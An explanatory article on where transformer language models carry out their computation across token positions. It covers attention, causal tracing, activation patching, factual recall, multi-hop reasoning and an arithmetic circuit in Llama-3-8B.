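# How much of a token's computation is performed at other token positions

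## How information moves between token positions

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word, a fragment of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Almost all such models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer runs a separate column of calculation for each input token, and the columns exchange information as they run. The last column produces the prediction of the next token, but part of the computation behind that prediction may have happened in earlier columns, over words that seem to have little to do with it. Explaining a model's answer, or checking what led to it, therefore requires knowing where the computation happened.

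### Columns and layers

Each place in the sequence is a token position, and its column is a stack of layers. Small models usually have 12 layers and large ones 96 or more, according to Jurafsky and Martin (2025) in *Speech and Language Processing*. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for the token at the bottom of the column and encodes the token's place in the sequence. Each layer then reads this vector and adds the result of its computation to it. An early layer's result therefore stays available to later layers unless one of them subtracts it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

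At the top of the column, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Every column does this, including those over the prompt. In "Thanks for all the", the column over "Thanks" predicts the second word, but the software discards this prediction because the prompt already contains that word.

A layer has two main parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward network). The MLP transforms the vector at one position without access to any other position. It expands the vector to a greater length, suppresses some of the resulting numbers, and compresses what remains to the original length. Jurafsky and Martin stress that attention is the only part of the layer that takes in information from other tokens.

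### Attention and the stored past

Attention consists of several heads that run side by side, 8 per layer in the original transformer and 32 in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. At every position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors. The query represents what the position is looking for, the key what it has on offer, and the value what it will hand over. The head at position i then compares its query qᵢ with the key kⱼ of every position j up to and including i:

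αᵢⱼ = softmax over j of ( qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ ), for j ≤ i

headᵢ = the sum over all j ≤ i of αᵢⱼ vⱼ

The dot product qᵢ · kⱼ is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing it by the square root of their dimension dₖ keeps it from getting too large. The weights αᵢⱼ sum to one, and the head's result is the weighted average of the value vectors. The output matrix maps this result to the dimension of the residual stream, and the model adds it in at position i. Elhage and colleagues point out that the queries and keys determine where a head reads, while the value and output matrices independently determine what it carries over.

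The condition j ≤ i is the causal mask. The software implements it by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. Without the mask, training a model to predict the next word would be pointless, because the model could copy that word from its input.

The mask also prevents new text from changing earlier columns, so the software can compute each position's keys and values once and store them in the KV cache. To generate another token, the model runs one new column and compares its queries with the stored keys at each layer. Later positions get information from earlier ones only through these stored keys and values.

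### The reading rule

Tang and Lu (2026), in *Turbo Connection*, put the whole arrangement into one equation. Let h(l, i) be the residual stream at position i after layer l. Then

h(l, i) = Blockₗ( h(l−1, i); h(l−1, 0), h(l−1, 1), …, h(l−1, i−1) )

where Blockₗ stands for everything that layer l does. Only layer l−1 appears on the right, and only positions up to i. So a result that forms at layer l of position s is available only to later layers, and only at position s or after it. On a diagram with the text running left to right and the layers stacked upwards, information travels up and to the right.

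If a column computes something at layer 20, a head at layer 10 of a later column cannot read it, even if the earlier column finished long before, because that head reads only what the earlier column held on entering layer 10. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the later column may then have to compute the same thing again.

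It also follows that a chain of dependent steps inside the network can't be longer than the number of layers, however long the prompt is. Tang and Lu regard this as a basic limit on a model's unwritten reasoning, and it applies equally to anything that blank positions might add. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, avoids this limit. The model feeds each written token into the first layer at a new position, so a conclusion from the top layer becomes input for the first. This passes on only the choice of token, not the rest of the top-layer vector.

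### One sum, three places to do it

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied what they call mental math, meaning arithmetic problems that a model answers in a single token with no written working. One of their examples is "42 + 20 - 15". With "=" added, the prompt has six positions in Llama-3-8B, not counting spaces and the start marker, because that model treats each of these numbers as one token. Qwen and Gemma models split numbers into digits and would need nine. The column over "=" has to produce the answer, 47.

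All of the arithmetic could happen in the last column, over "=". The columns over 42, 20 and 15 would then only represent their own numbers. In some middle layer, attention heads at "=" would copy the three values into the last column, and the MLPs above them would add and subtract.

The model could also compute 42 + 20 before the text reaches "=". A head at "20" reads 42 and the plus sign, and an MLP there computes 62. In later layers, heads at "=" fetch 62 from "20" and 15 from "15", leaving only the subtraction. Mamidanna and colleagues describe this possibility, although the circuit they isolate does the arithmetic at the last position. The partial sum must be ready before the heads at "=" read it. If they read at layer 16 and the column over "20" produces 62 only at layer 20, the partial sum comes too late. The column over "20" also has no access to later tokens, so the 62 may turn out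 to be useless, as it would if "× 3" came next.

The work could also be split across positions. The column over "15" has access to all three numbers and could compute that the answer ends in 7, while the column over "=" estimates that it is in the forties. Real models may well use a similarly messy method. Mamidanna and colleagues cite earlier research in which models did arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, each good for a limited range of inputs, rather than with one algorithm.

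In each case the model prints 47. Testing it on more sums of this form would not distinguish the cases, because it could get them all right in each case. Outputs show which function the network computes, but not where it computes it. Finding 47 in the column over "=" would not distinguish the cases either, because the answer has to end up there in all of them.

### What "how much" can mean

Researchers who put a number on the work done elsewhere have measured at least four different things, and the numbers need not agree.

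The share of attention that crosses positions is the easiest measure to obtain, because every run computes the attention weights αᵢⱼ. These weights might show that a head at "=" puts 0.8 of its weight on "20", but they don't show whether the head fetches the number 20 or the sum 62. They also don't show how much information arrives, because, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains, the head multiplies the weight by a value vector that may be tiny. By the middle layers, the column over "20" may also contain information from "42", so attention to one position can deliver information from another.

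Attention heads in many models place a great deal of weight on the start marker at the beginning of the prompt, even though it can't supply any information about the question. Under the causal mask, that position can attend only to itself, so its vectors are the same whatever the rest of the prompt is. Such a position is called an attention sink. A head's weights must sum to one, so the head has to put its weight somewhere even when no position holds relevant information.

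Another measure is how much accuracy the model loses when an experimenter blocks a route between positions. Attention knockout does this by setting chosen attention scores to minus infinity, as the causal mask does, so that "=" can no longer attend to "20" in, say, layers 10 to 20. Ablation instead removes an activation, usually by replacing it with zeros, its average over many prompts, or its value from another prompt. Mamidanna and colleagues measure the faithfulness of what remains, which is its accuracy on the prompts that the full model answers correctly. Llama-3-8B answers 93.2% of sums of the present form correctly, so this restriction excludes few of them.

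A drop in accuracy is stronger evidence than an attention weight, but it can overstate or understate a component's importance. Replacing an activation with zeros may put later layers into a state that never occurs in normal use, and so make the model fail even if it didn't need anything in that activation. Ferrando and colleagues also describe self-repair, where other components compensate for the missing one, so a component that normally matters appears unnecessary. Mamidanna and colleagues encountered a clear case of overstated importance when blocking attention to the start marker severely reduced performance, even though the marker could not have carried any information about the numbers. They left attention to the marker unblocked in all their experiments.

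In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts and copy an activation from one run into the other. Suppose they copy the activation over "20" in "42 + 20 - 15 =" into the same place in "52 + 20 - 15 =", where the answer is 57. The token is 20 in both prompts, so the copy changes nothing if the column over it represents only its own number. If the answer moves from 57 towards 47, the column held something that depended on 42, and the last position used it. Researchers often report the fraction of the gap between the two runs that the copy closes. They copy from an original prompt into an altered one to see what the activation restores, or in the opposite direction to see what breaks.

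The last measure is the uplift, the accuracy that extra positions add. It is the model's score with filler tokens, such as a row of dots, before the answer, minus its score on the same prompt without them. A positive uplift shows that the model can use additional columns. An uplift of zero is little evidence of how the model uses the ordinary columns over 42, 20 and 15, because both prompts contain them.

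### Moving a number and computing with it

Two further methods examine what a position holds. One is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from the model's activations, such as the running total in the column over "20". Ferrando and colleagues caution that an accurate probe does not show that the model uses the information, and that the probe may have learned to do the task itself. The second problem is acute in arithmetic. If a head has copied 42 into the column over "20", and the column represents each number along its own direction, even a linear probe can add 42 and 20 and output 62 when the model has not computed that sum.

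The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last, to rank the vocabulary tokens. A "62" near the top of the ranking at position "20" would suggest that the sum is stored there, but its absence would prove little, since the column could hold the sum in a form that the final matrix does not pick up. The upper layers of that column are also used to predict the token after "20".

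Both methods have difficulty separating the movement of information from computation on it. Elhage and colleagues describe the basic action of a head as moving information from one residual stream to another, and they believe that part of a position's residual stream is often reserved for information about other tokens. A trace of 42 at "20" is therefore ordinary and isn't evidence of addition. Heads also transform the information they move, but Beckmann and Queloz still treat the MLPs, which hold more than two thirds of a model's parameters, as the main site of computation within a position.

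Mamidanna and colleagues also distinguish input-specific from task-general computation. Adding 42 to 20 is input-specific, because it depends on the particular numbers in the prompt. Recognising that the prompt calls for arithmetic on three numbers is task-general. They also classify turning the token "20" into a representation of a quantity as task-general. Early columns can therefore do task-general work without computing any of the sum. If an ablation at "20" makes the answer wrong, it may have removed a partial result, or only the information that the prompt calls for a sum.

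A patch between two prompts with the same intermediate sum can show whether the heads at "=" fetch a stored sum or separate numbers. Both "42 + 20 - 15 =" and "32 + 30 - 15 =" pass through 62. The patch replaces the column over "20" in the first run, from the middle layers upward, with the column over "30" from the second. If the heads fetch a finished sum from that column, they still get 62, and the answer stays 47. If they fetch separate numbers, they get 42 from one column and 30 from the other, and the answer becomes 57.

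## Tracing which positions a recalled fact comes from

Recall of simple facts provides some of the clearest evidence that models do work at earlier positions. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model continues with "Seattle". The prompt doesn't contain that word, so the model has to retrieve it from its parameters. It could do this at the landmark's name, at the last position, or partly at each. The causal mask prevents computation at the name from using the words that follow. The model can therefore retrieve facts about the Space Needle there, but that computation can't depend on which fact the prompt asks for.

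### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a form of activation patching that they call causal tracing. It takes three runs of the same model on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the researchers save the residual stream at every position and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of the tokens that name the subject, here the Space Needle. The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of these vectors, so the model usually loses the answer.
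3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the saved clean vector at one position and one layer. Everything after that point runs normally.

Let P be the probability of the right answer in the clean run, P\* its probability in the corrupted run, and P\*(i, l) its probability when the clean vector is back at position i and layer l. Then

total effect = P − P\*

indirect effect of position i at layer l = P\*(i, l) − P\*

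Meng and colleagues ran this on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, completes correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoration helped most at the last position in the upper layers and at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. The first result is expected, because restoring the final layer's vector at the last position restores the whole prediction. At the subject's last token, restoring a single vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average.

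That is nearly half of the total effect, but it doesn't mean that the model does half of the computation at that token. The same information passes through many vectors on its way to the output, and restoring any one of them recovers some of the same points, so their shares would add up to far more than 100%.

Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of only the MLPs or only the attention heads to see which mattered. Restoring single layers had almost no effect, so they restored ten adjacent layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention 1.6. In another test, they froze the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state and restored a clean vector below them. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of it. The middle MLPs therefore seem to turn the subject's name into something that later positions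 need. Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLPs recall properties of the subject, which attention then copies to the last position.

A recalled fact usually comes from the last token of the name, but not always. For the manufacturer of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", and recalling the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters did not depend on "Electric".

### Blocking the route to the last position

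Causal tracing finds vectors that are sufficient to restore an answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, instead looked for the point where the information moves. They applied attention knockout to the same GPT-2 model and to the 28-layer GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts that each model completed correctly. One prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple".

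Blocking the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. The last position therefore takes in the relation (such as ownership) before it takes in the subject. Each knockout covered nine adjacent layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in one layer may already have reached the last position in a lower layer.

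Geva and colleagues then examined the subject's column with the logit lens. They took the 50 highest-ranked tokens at the last subject position and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose with depth to almost 50%. For "Iron Man", the list at layer 40 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Setting the MLP outputs to zero in ten consecutive early layers lowered the share by about 88%, while doing the same to the attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. They use the term "enrichment" for this accumulation of subject attributes in the column, most of which are not needed to complete the prompt.

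The model still has to select the answer at the last position. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the answer was the top-ranked token in attention's update to the last position in at least one layer. The figure for MLP updates was 31.3%. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention figure to 30.2%.

When a head extracted the answer from the subject's column, the answer ranked about 1,000th there on average, so the heads were doing more than copying a finished answer. For 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2, some head's own matrices mapped a token of the subject to the answer. Part of the lookup therefore happens in the head, between the two positions, and crediting that part to either position is somewhat arbitrary. Still, a good deal of input-specific work happens at the subject, whereas in the arithmetic circuit of Mamidanna and colleagues that work happens at the last position.

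### Newer models, and facts with a date

Later studies mostly agree that the last subject token is important for recall, but they disagree about which component matters most there. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models. GPT and Llama models showed the earlier pattern, in which recall depends mainly on early MLPs at the last subject token. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention at that token mattered more. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that MLPs were the main site in all four of its models, including Qwen, where early attention made a secondary contribution. Some of these models fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Their recall was more spread out, but the last subject token was still prominent in each of them.

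Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured how early the model finishes the computation it needs at the subject's positions. They took the subject's vectors at some layer and fed them unchanged into all higher layers, which prevented any further computation at those positions. The model still gave the right answer when they froze the vectors after layer 4.6 of 32, on average, in Llama 3.1 8B, or layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. But replacing the vectors above that layer with those of another subject made the answer wrong in over 99% of cases, so later positions continue to read from the subject's positions long after the necessary computation there is finished.

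Most of their prompts put the relation before the name, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The computation at the name's positions can therefore depend on the relation, and it could retrieve just the language instead of a broad set of attributes. This makes the early finish less directly comparable with the enrichment that Geva and colleagues observed.

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) tests more directly what an earlier position can combine. It uses prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid, and changes the year to 2020, which makes the answer Juventus. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, blocking the subject tokens from attending to the year hurt the prediction when the block was in early to middle layers. Blocking the last position from attending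 to the year hurt it when the block was in the middle layers or later. So information about the year reaches the last position both through the player's name and directly.

They then copied the vector over the last token of the name from the prompt with one year into the prompt with the other. The score of the club for the copied year rose, the score of the club for the other year fell, and the scores of the player's other clubs barely changed. So the column over the name contains something that depends on the year.

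The column might contain only the year, which later layers could combine with the player at the last position. To check this, Niwa and colleagues estimated a general shift for each year from other subjects and added that instead. This shift recovered at most about a quarter of the effect, so most of what the column contains is specific to this player in this year. The equivalent result for the sum in the previous section would be finding 62 over "20" and showing that the model uses it.

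### Which head moves what

The experiments so far treat all the heads in a layer alike, but some heads have roles that researchers can describe individually. The best known are induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a previous-token head at "sat" copies information about "cat" into that column. At the second "cat", an induction head in a later layer relies on that information to locate "sat" and raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.

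*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads play a major role in how models pick up patterns from their prompt, beyond literal copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests their role causally on synthetic token sequences. With their induction heads removed, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted at chance level, and a model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

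In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, performs the whole task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. They worked backwards from the output. At each step they took one head's contribution to the components they had already identified, replaced it with that head's value from a sentence with three unrelated names, and checked whether the preference for "Mary" shrank. They identified 26 heads in seven classes this way.

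| Class of head | Where it works | Where it reads | What it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | the name that came just before |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | the position of the earlier "John" |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | the position of the earlier "John", by another route |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | which name and which position to avoid |
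| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | the name "Mary", as the answer |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | the names | the same names with the opposite sign, which lowers their scores |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | mostly the names | the answer, if the name movers are missing |

The model detects the repetition at the second "John", five tokens before the answer. The S-inhibition heads then carry both the name "John" and the position of its first occurrence to the end, and the position has the larger effect. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals with altered sentences that reversed one and preserved the other. The position signal works like a pointer that one column passes to another, where a head uses it to select where to read. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes a related way of retrieving entities from a prompt, in which the model passes a pointer to the last position and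 looks up the entity only there.

The 26 heads alone reach 87% of the full model's score difference between "Mary" and "John", measured before softmax. The circuit also suggested a way to make the model err more often. After an extra sentence that mentions Mary a second time, the model scored "John" higher in 23% of cases, compared with 0.7% normally. The circuit is a good account of what moves between positions but a poor one of what happens within them, because it covers only attention. The researchers left all the MLPs in place, and the model could not do the task when they removed every MLP after the first layer.

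### Questions that need two facts

Completing "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" requires knowing that the singer is Stevie Wonder and that his mother was called Lula. The prompt never names Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for signs of him in the column over the last token of the description, "the singer of 'Superstition'". They used 45,595 such prompts and three LLaMA 2 models.

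The test of the first step was whether changing another song title to "Superstition" made Stevie Wonder's name more probable in that column, as measured with the logit lens. It did in about 70% of cases, where chance would give 50%. The test of the second step was whether strengthening the trace of his name there moved the model's output towards its answer to the direct question about Stevie Wonder's mother. This happened in 60% of cases. Both steps succeeded together in 40% of cases, against 25% by chance. Results varied a lot between types of question, with some above 80%. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second.

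In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced two-step recall across token positions in six LLaMA and Pythia models. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for example, a model can first identify the performer and then recall the spouse. They removed questions that a model could answer without the song title or without the word "performer", since these need no intermediate step. To read a vector, they used a method called Patchscopes, which involved copying the vector into a second prompt that elicits descriptions of entities and checking whom the model described.

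The intermediate answer, such as John Lennon for "Imagine", appeared at the position of the entity named in the question in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly in early layers. When the model answered correctly, the final answer, such as Yoko Ono, appeared at the last position in 71% to 86% of cases. In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, the intermediate answer first appeared at layer 7.7 on average, and the final answer at layer 16.9. Based on knockouts and the other readings, the transfer between the two positions happened mostly in the middle layers.

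This may explain why models fail at questions when they know both facts. If Lennon's name reaches the last position only at layer 20, the layers that store the fact about his wife may already have run. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They saved a vector from a later layer, ran the prompt again, and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer, so that it passed through the layers in between a second time. This corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and position.

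Some of the 66% may have been repaired by luck, because a repair counted if any pair of source and target layers gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. Biran and colleagues had no way to choose the pair in advance and do not propose back-patching as a practical method. Still, the result shows that the network often contains what is needed to answer correctly but applies it in the wrong order.

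Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, question whether the steps happen in a fixed order. They used Patchscopes on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with questions of two to four steps. On two-step questions, they also found that the bridge entity became readable before the final answer. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable first, at layer 4.2 on average at the last position, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject's positions at layer 5.6. They think that early layers recall many loosely related entities at several positions, and that later attention selects among them.

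An entity readable at layer 4 might be little more than a good guess from the wording, and the first layer at which a method can read something is a noisy measure. But Liu and colleagues also found all the entities in the chain, often including the final answer, in the subject's column. This is quite possible in a question like the one about "Imagine", where both relations come before the song title. It is probably too simple to say that the subject's column takes one step and the last column takes the other.

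Work on models trained for the purpose points to another obstacle. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) locates the bridge entity at the position of the first relation by layer 5, after which the final answer begins to rise at the second relation. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), models failed on combinations of facts they had not seen together in training. They had learned the bridge entity as the output of one fact and as the input to another, but nothing in training required them to treat the two as the same. Adding examples that map each bridge entity to itself connected the two roles.

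How often large models succeed depends heavily on the type of fact. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) reports success rates without written steps of 8.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.6% for GPT-4o, both leading models at the time. The rates were above 80% when the bridge entity was a country and below 7% when it was a year. Later models do better on some such questions when given filler tokens (discussed in a later section).

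### Choices that change the result

Causal tracing with noise can exaggerate how concentrated recall is. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares noise with matched prompts, where "The Colosseum is in" replaces "The Eiffel Tower is in". In GPT-2 XL, the peak for MLPs at the last subject token was two to five times higher with noise than with matched prompts, where it hardly stood out.

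Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that it never encounters in normal text. In the circuit for identifying indirect objects, for example, noise made a duplicate-token head in the first layer look harmful, although the head normally helps. The gap may also arise partly because the two methods remove different information. Noise hides even the fact that the subject is a landmark, whereas the Colosseum prompt preserves this and changes only which landmark it is. Matched prompts are the better comparison for input-specific computation, and Zhang and Nanda also recommend them.

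They also recommend measuring the difference between the right and wrong answers' scores instead of the right answer's probability. If corruption has already pushed that probability close to zero, patching can't lower it much further, so a component that works against the answer may go unnoticed. But no metric identifies every component. When they patched single heads in GPT-2 small and measured score differences, they identified only one of the three name movers, whichever corruption they used.

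Restoring a window of several layers at once also affects the result. Zhang and Nanda got sharper peaks by restoring adjacent MLPs together than by adding up their separate effects. A reported peak "at layer 17" may therefore describe a block of ten layers around it. This makes the layer less precise than the position, because all the layers in a window are restored at the same token position.

How researchers switch off a component can affect how important it appears. In the Qwen models that Choe and colleagues studied, restoring early attention had a large effect, but replacing its output with the corrupted version hardly reduced the recovery. Its contribution became clear only when they set the output to zero.

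### Backups, and edits that work elsewhere

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small at once, the preference for "Mary" fell by only 5%, though they had expected the task to fail. In a clear case of self-repair, other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying. The researchers called the eight strongest of these heads "backup name movers" and guessed that they result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network.

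The circuit may omit other backups. When Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found gaps of up to 87% of the original preference. Similarly, Hochman and colleagues found that for about 80% of facts, a different set of layers within the subject's column, usually deeper in the network, could also produce the answer. They don't know whether the model normally uses these layers. Either way, a small effect from blocking a route is weak evidence that the route carries nothing.

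Model editing is a different way to check the results of causal tracing. If a fact is stored where tracing finds it, changing the parameters there should be the best way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues developed ROME to do this. It changes one MLP matrix so that, for example, the vector for "Space Needle" retrieves Paris instead of Seattle. The method worked well, which they took as support for their account.

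Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, repeated the comparison for 652 individual facts in GPT-J. At layer 6, the layer usually edited, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to change (correlation −0.13). The correlation was close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME edits scored above 96% in every layer tested except the last.

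Hochman and colleagues explain the mismatch by suggesting that recall may take several steps in the subject's column, in which case an edit can succeed by interrupting any necessary step, wherever the fact is stored. The mismatch also concerns layers, not positions. Hase and colleagues took the largest tracing effect across all tokens in each layer, and ROME always writes its change for the last token of the subject. Their result undermines the claim that a particular middle layer stores a fact, but leaves open whether the model retrieves the fact at the subject's name.

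## Finding how much computation can be left to the last position

The recall experiments mostly tested which positions matter. Another approach is to find how much communication between positions can be removed before the model fails at the task. Mamidanna and colleagues did this for mental arithmetic, removing communication in stages until accuracy fell. This left a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task without the rest. They call it All-for-One because the other positions only supply the last one with numbers.

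### Hiding the other numbers from a column

Suppose the prompt is "42 + 20 + 15 =", and the question is whether the column over "20" needs to know about 42 in the early layers. Blocking its attention to everything before it would also hide the fact that the prompt is a sum. Mamidanna and colleagues instead introduced context-aware mean ablation (CAMA). They run the model on many sums that have 20 in second place and random numbers elsewhere, average the residual stream over "20" at a chosen layer, and put this average in place of the real vector:

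x̃ₜ = E[ m(x′, t, L_wait) ], with x′ drawn from P(x | xₜ)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, P(x | xₜ) is the distribution of prompts of the same type with xₜ at position t, and m(x′, t, L_wait) is the residual stream at position t after the first L_wait layers. The average still represents 20 and its place in a sum, but it contains no information about 42. If the column had computed 62, the average would mix 62 with every other partial sum from 20 to 120.

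Their second technique, attention-based peeking, is a form of attention knockout. For each position at each layer, they choose which positions it can attend to and block the rest. With "full peeking", a position can attend to every position up to and including itself, as usual. With "self-peeking", it can attend only to itself and the start marker.

They score a circuit s by its faithfulness to the full model m:

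faithfulness(s) = E[ s(x) = y | m(x) = y ]

Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy on the prompts x for which the full model gives the correct answer y. Other researchers define it differently. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) places the circuit's score on a scale where 0 is the score with everything ablated and 1 is the full model's score. Faithfulness figures from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

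### Fifteen layers of waiting and two of transfer

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, numbered here from 0 to 31. For sums of the form A + B + C, with numbers from 0 to 100, the researchers proceeded in three steps:

1. They applied CAMA to more and more of the early layers. Faithfulness stayed high as long as the waiting period covered at most layers 0 to 14, and collapsed when it included layer 15.
2. With this waiting period in place, they restricted every position except the last to self-peeking in all higher layers. Accuracy did not fall, so the columns over the numbers don't need each other's values at any layer.
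3. They then reduced the number of layers in which the last position could attend to the others. Two layers, 15 and 16, were enough.

The resulting circuit has a faithfulness of 0.995. From layer 17 onwards, the last column works alone.

The other positions still do necessary computation during the waiting period. Ending this period at or before layer 6 made the circuit worse, even when the last position had more layers in which to read from them. In the transfer layers, the other positions attend only to themselves, so they can't pick up the general context that CAMA preserves.

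Very few heads carry the numbers. The researchers started with the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 and repeatedly removed the one that mattered least. With only five left, the circuit still got 95.5% of sums right. Of those five, head 21 of layer 16 attends to the first number, head 13 of layer 15 to the second, and head 3 of layer 15 to the third. These three heads were also among the most important for A + B − C.

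### Prompts and models on which it fails

The same circuit performs very differently when the addition appears in another form. The Pythia and GPT-J rows are for circuits fitted separately to those models.

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy of full model | Faithfulness of circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | A + B + C | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| Llama-3-8B | A + B − C | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| Llama-3-8B | A − B + C | 0.296 | 0.312 |
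| Llama-3-8B | A + B | 0.962 | 0.854 |
| Llama-3-8B | A × B | 0.937 | 0.710 |
| Llama-3-8B | "The sum of A and B is" | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3-8B | Word problem: John has A cookies, Jane has B, how many together | 0.998 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3-8B | Python program that prints a + b | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Pythia-6.9B | A + B | 0.584 | 0.620 |
| GPT-J-6B | A + B | 0.559 | 0.647 |

The full model solves nearly all the word problems and Python programs, but the circuit solves almost none. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that such prompts need additional components that process language or code. However, they kept the waiting and transfer layers they had found for bare sums, so the failure doesn't show whether the numbers pass through other positions before reaching the last one, or reach it directly but in different layers. In the Python program, for instance, the column over the "a" in the print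 statement might first fetch the value of a, and CAMA would erase that value.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, provide some evidence that addition stays at the last position when the format of the problem changes. They trained probes on Llama-3-8B for symbolic sums, word problems and Python code. In all three formats, the answer first became reliably readable at the last position, at layer 19, and many of the same MLP neurons were important there. When the model got a problem right in one format and wrong in another, copying the activations of these shared neurons from the correct run corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. This may be partly because late neurons already encode the answer, so copying their activations also copies the answer. The study also left attention intact and did not test the routes by which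 the numbers reach the last position. The formats may well differ in those routes.

Results were weaker in Pythia and GPT-J, two older models. Their best circuits had nine layers of waiting followed by seven or eight of transfer, and faithfulness ranged from 0.44 to 0.79 across the four basic operations. There was also no sharp boundary between settings that worked and settings that failed. Neither model is good at arithmetic, and both got too few three-number sums right to be worth testing on them. Low accuracy may also explain the result for A − B + C in Llama-3-8B, since a model that is usually wrong may not have a consistent method. Llama-3.1-8B gets 97.7% of these problems right, and the circuit reaches a faithfulness of 0.967 in that model.

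The method also requires each number to be a single token. If "42" were two tokens, the column over "2" would have to read the "4" to represent the number, and CAMA would erase that information. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes that newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a single token for every number of up to three digits. But the result doesn't automatically carry over to Qwen, which has to combine digits from several positions before or while it adds.

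### Other ways of making tokens wait

Mamidanna and colleagues tried four alternatives to CAMA for the waiting layers:

- copying the input vector for "20" directly to the end of the waiting period
- averaging over prompts filled with random vocabulary tokens instead of sums
- letting each token attend only to itself and the start marker
- running "20" by itself after a start marker and using the vector from that run

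All four gave a faithfulness of zero. Researchers who had tried only one of them would probably have concluded that the columns over the numbers must exchange information early on. Those columns do need early information about the type of problem, but they don't need to exchange information about the numbers that early. The researchers think the first two methods failed because they gave the later layers vectors unlike any they normally receive, and the other two because they removed context about the structure of the sum.

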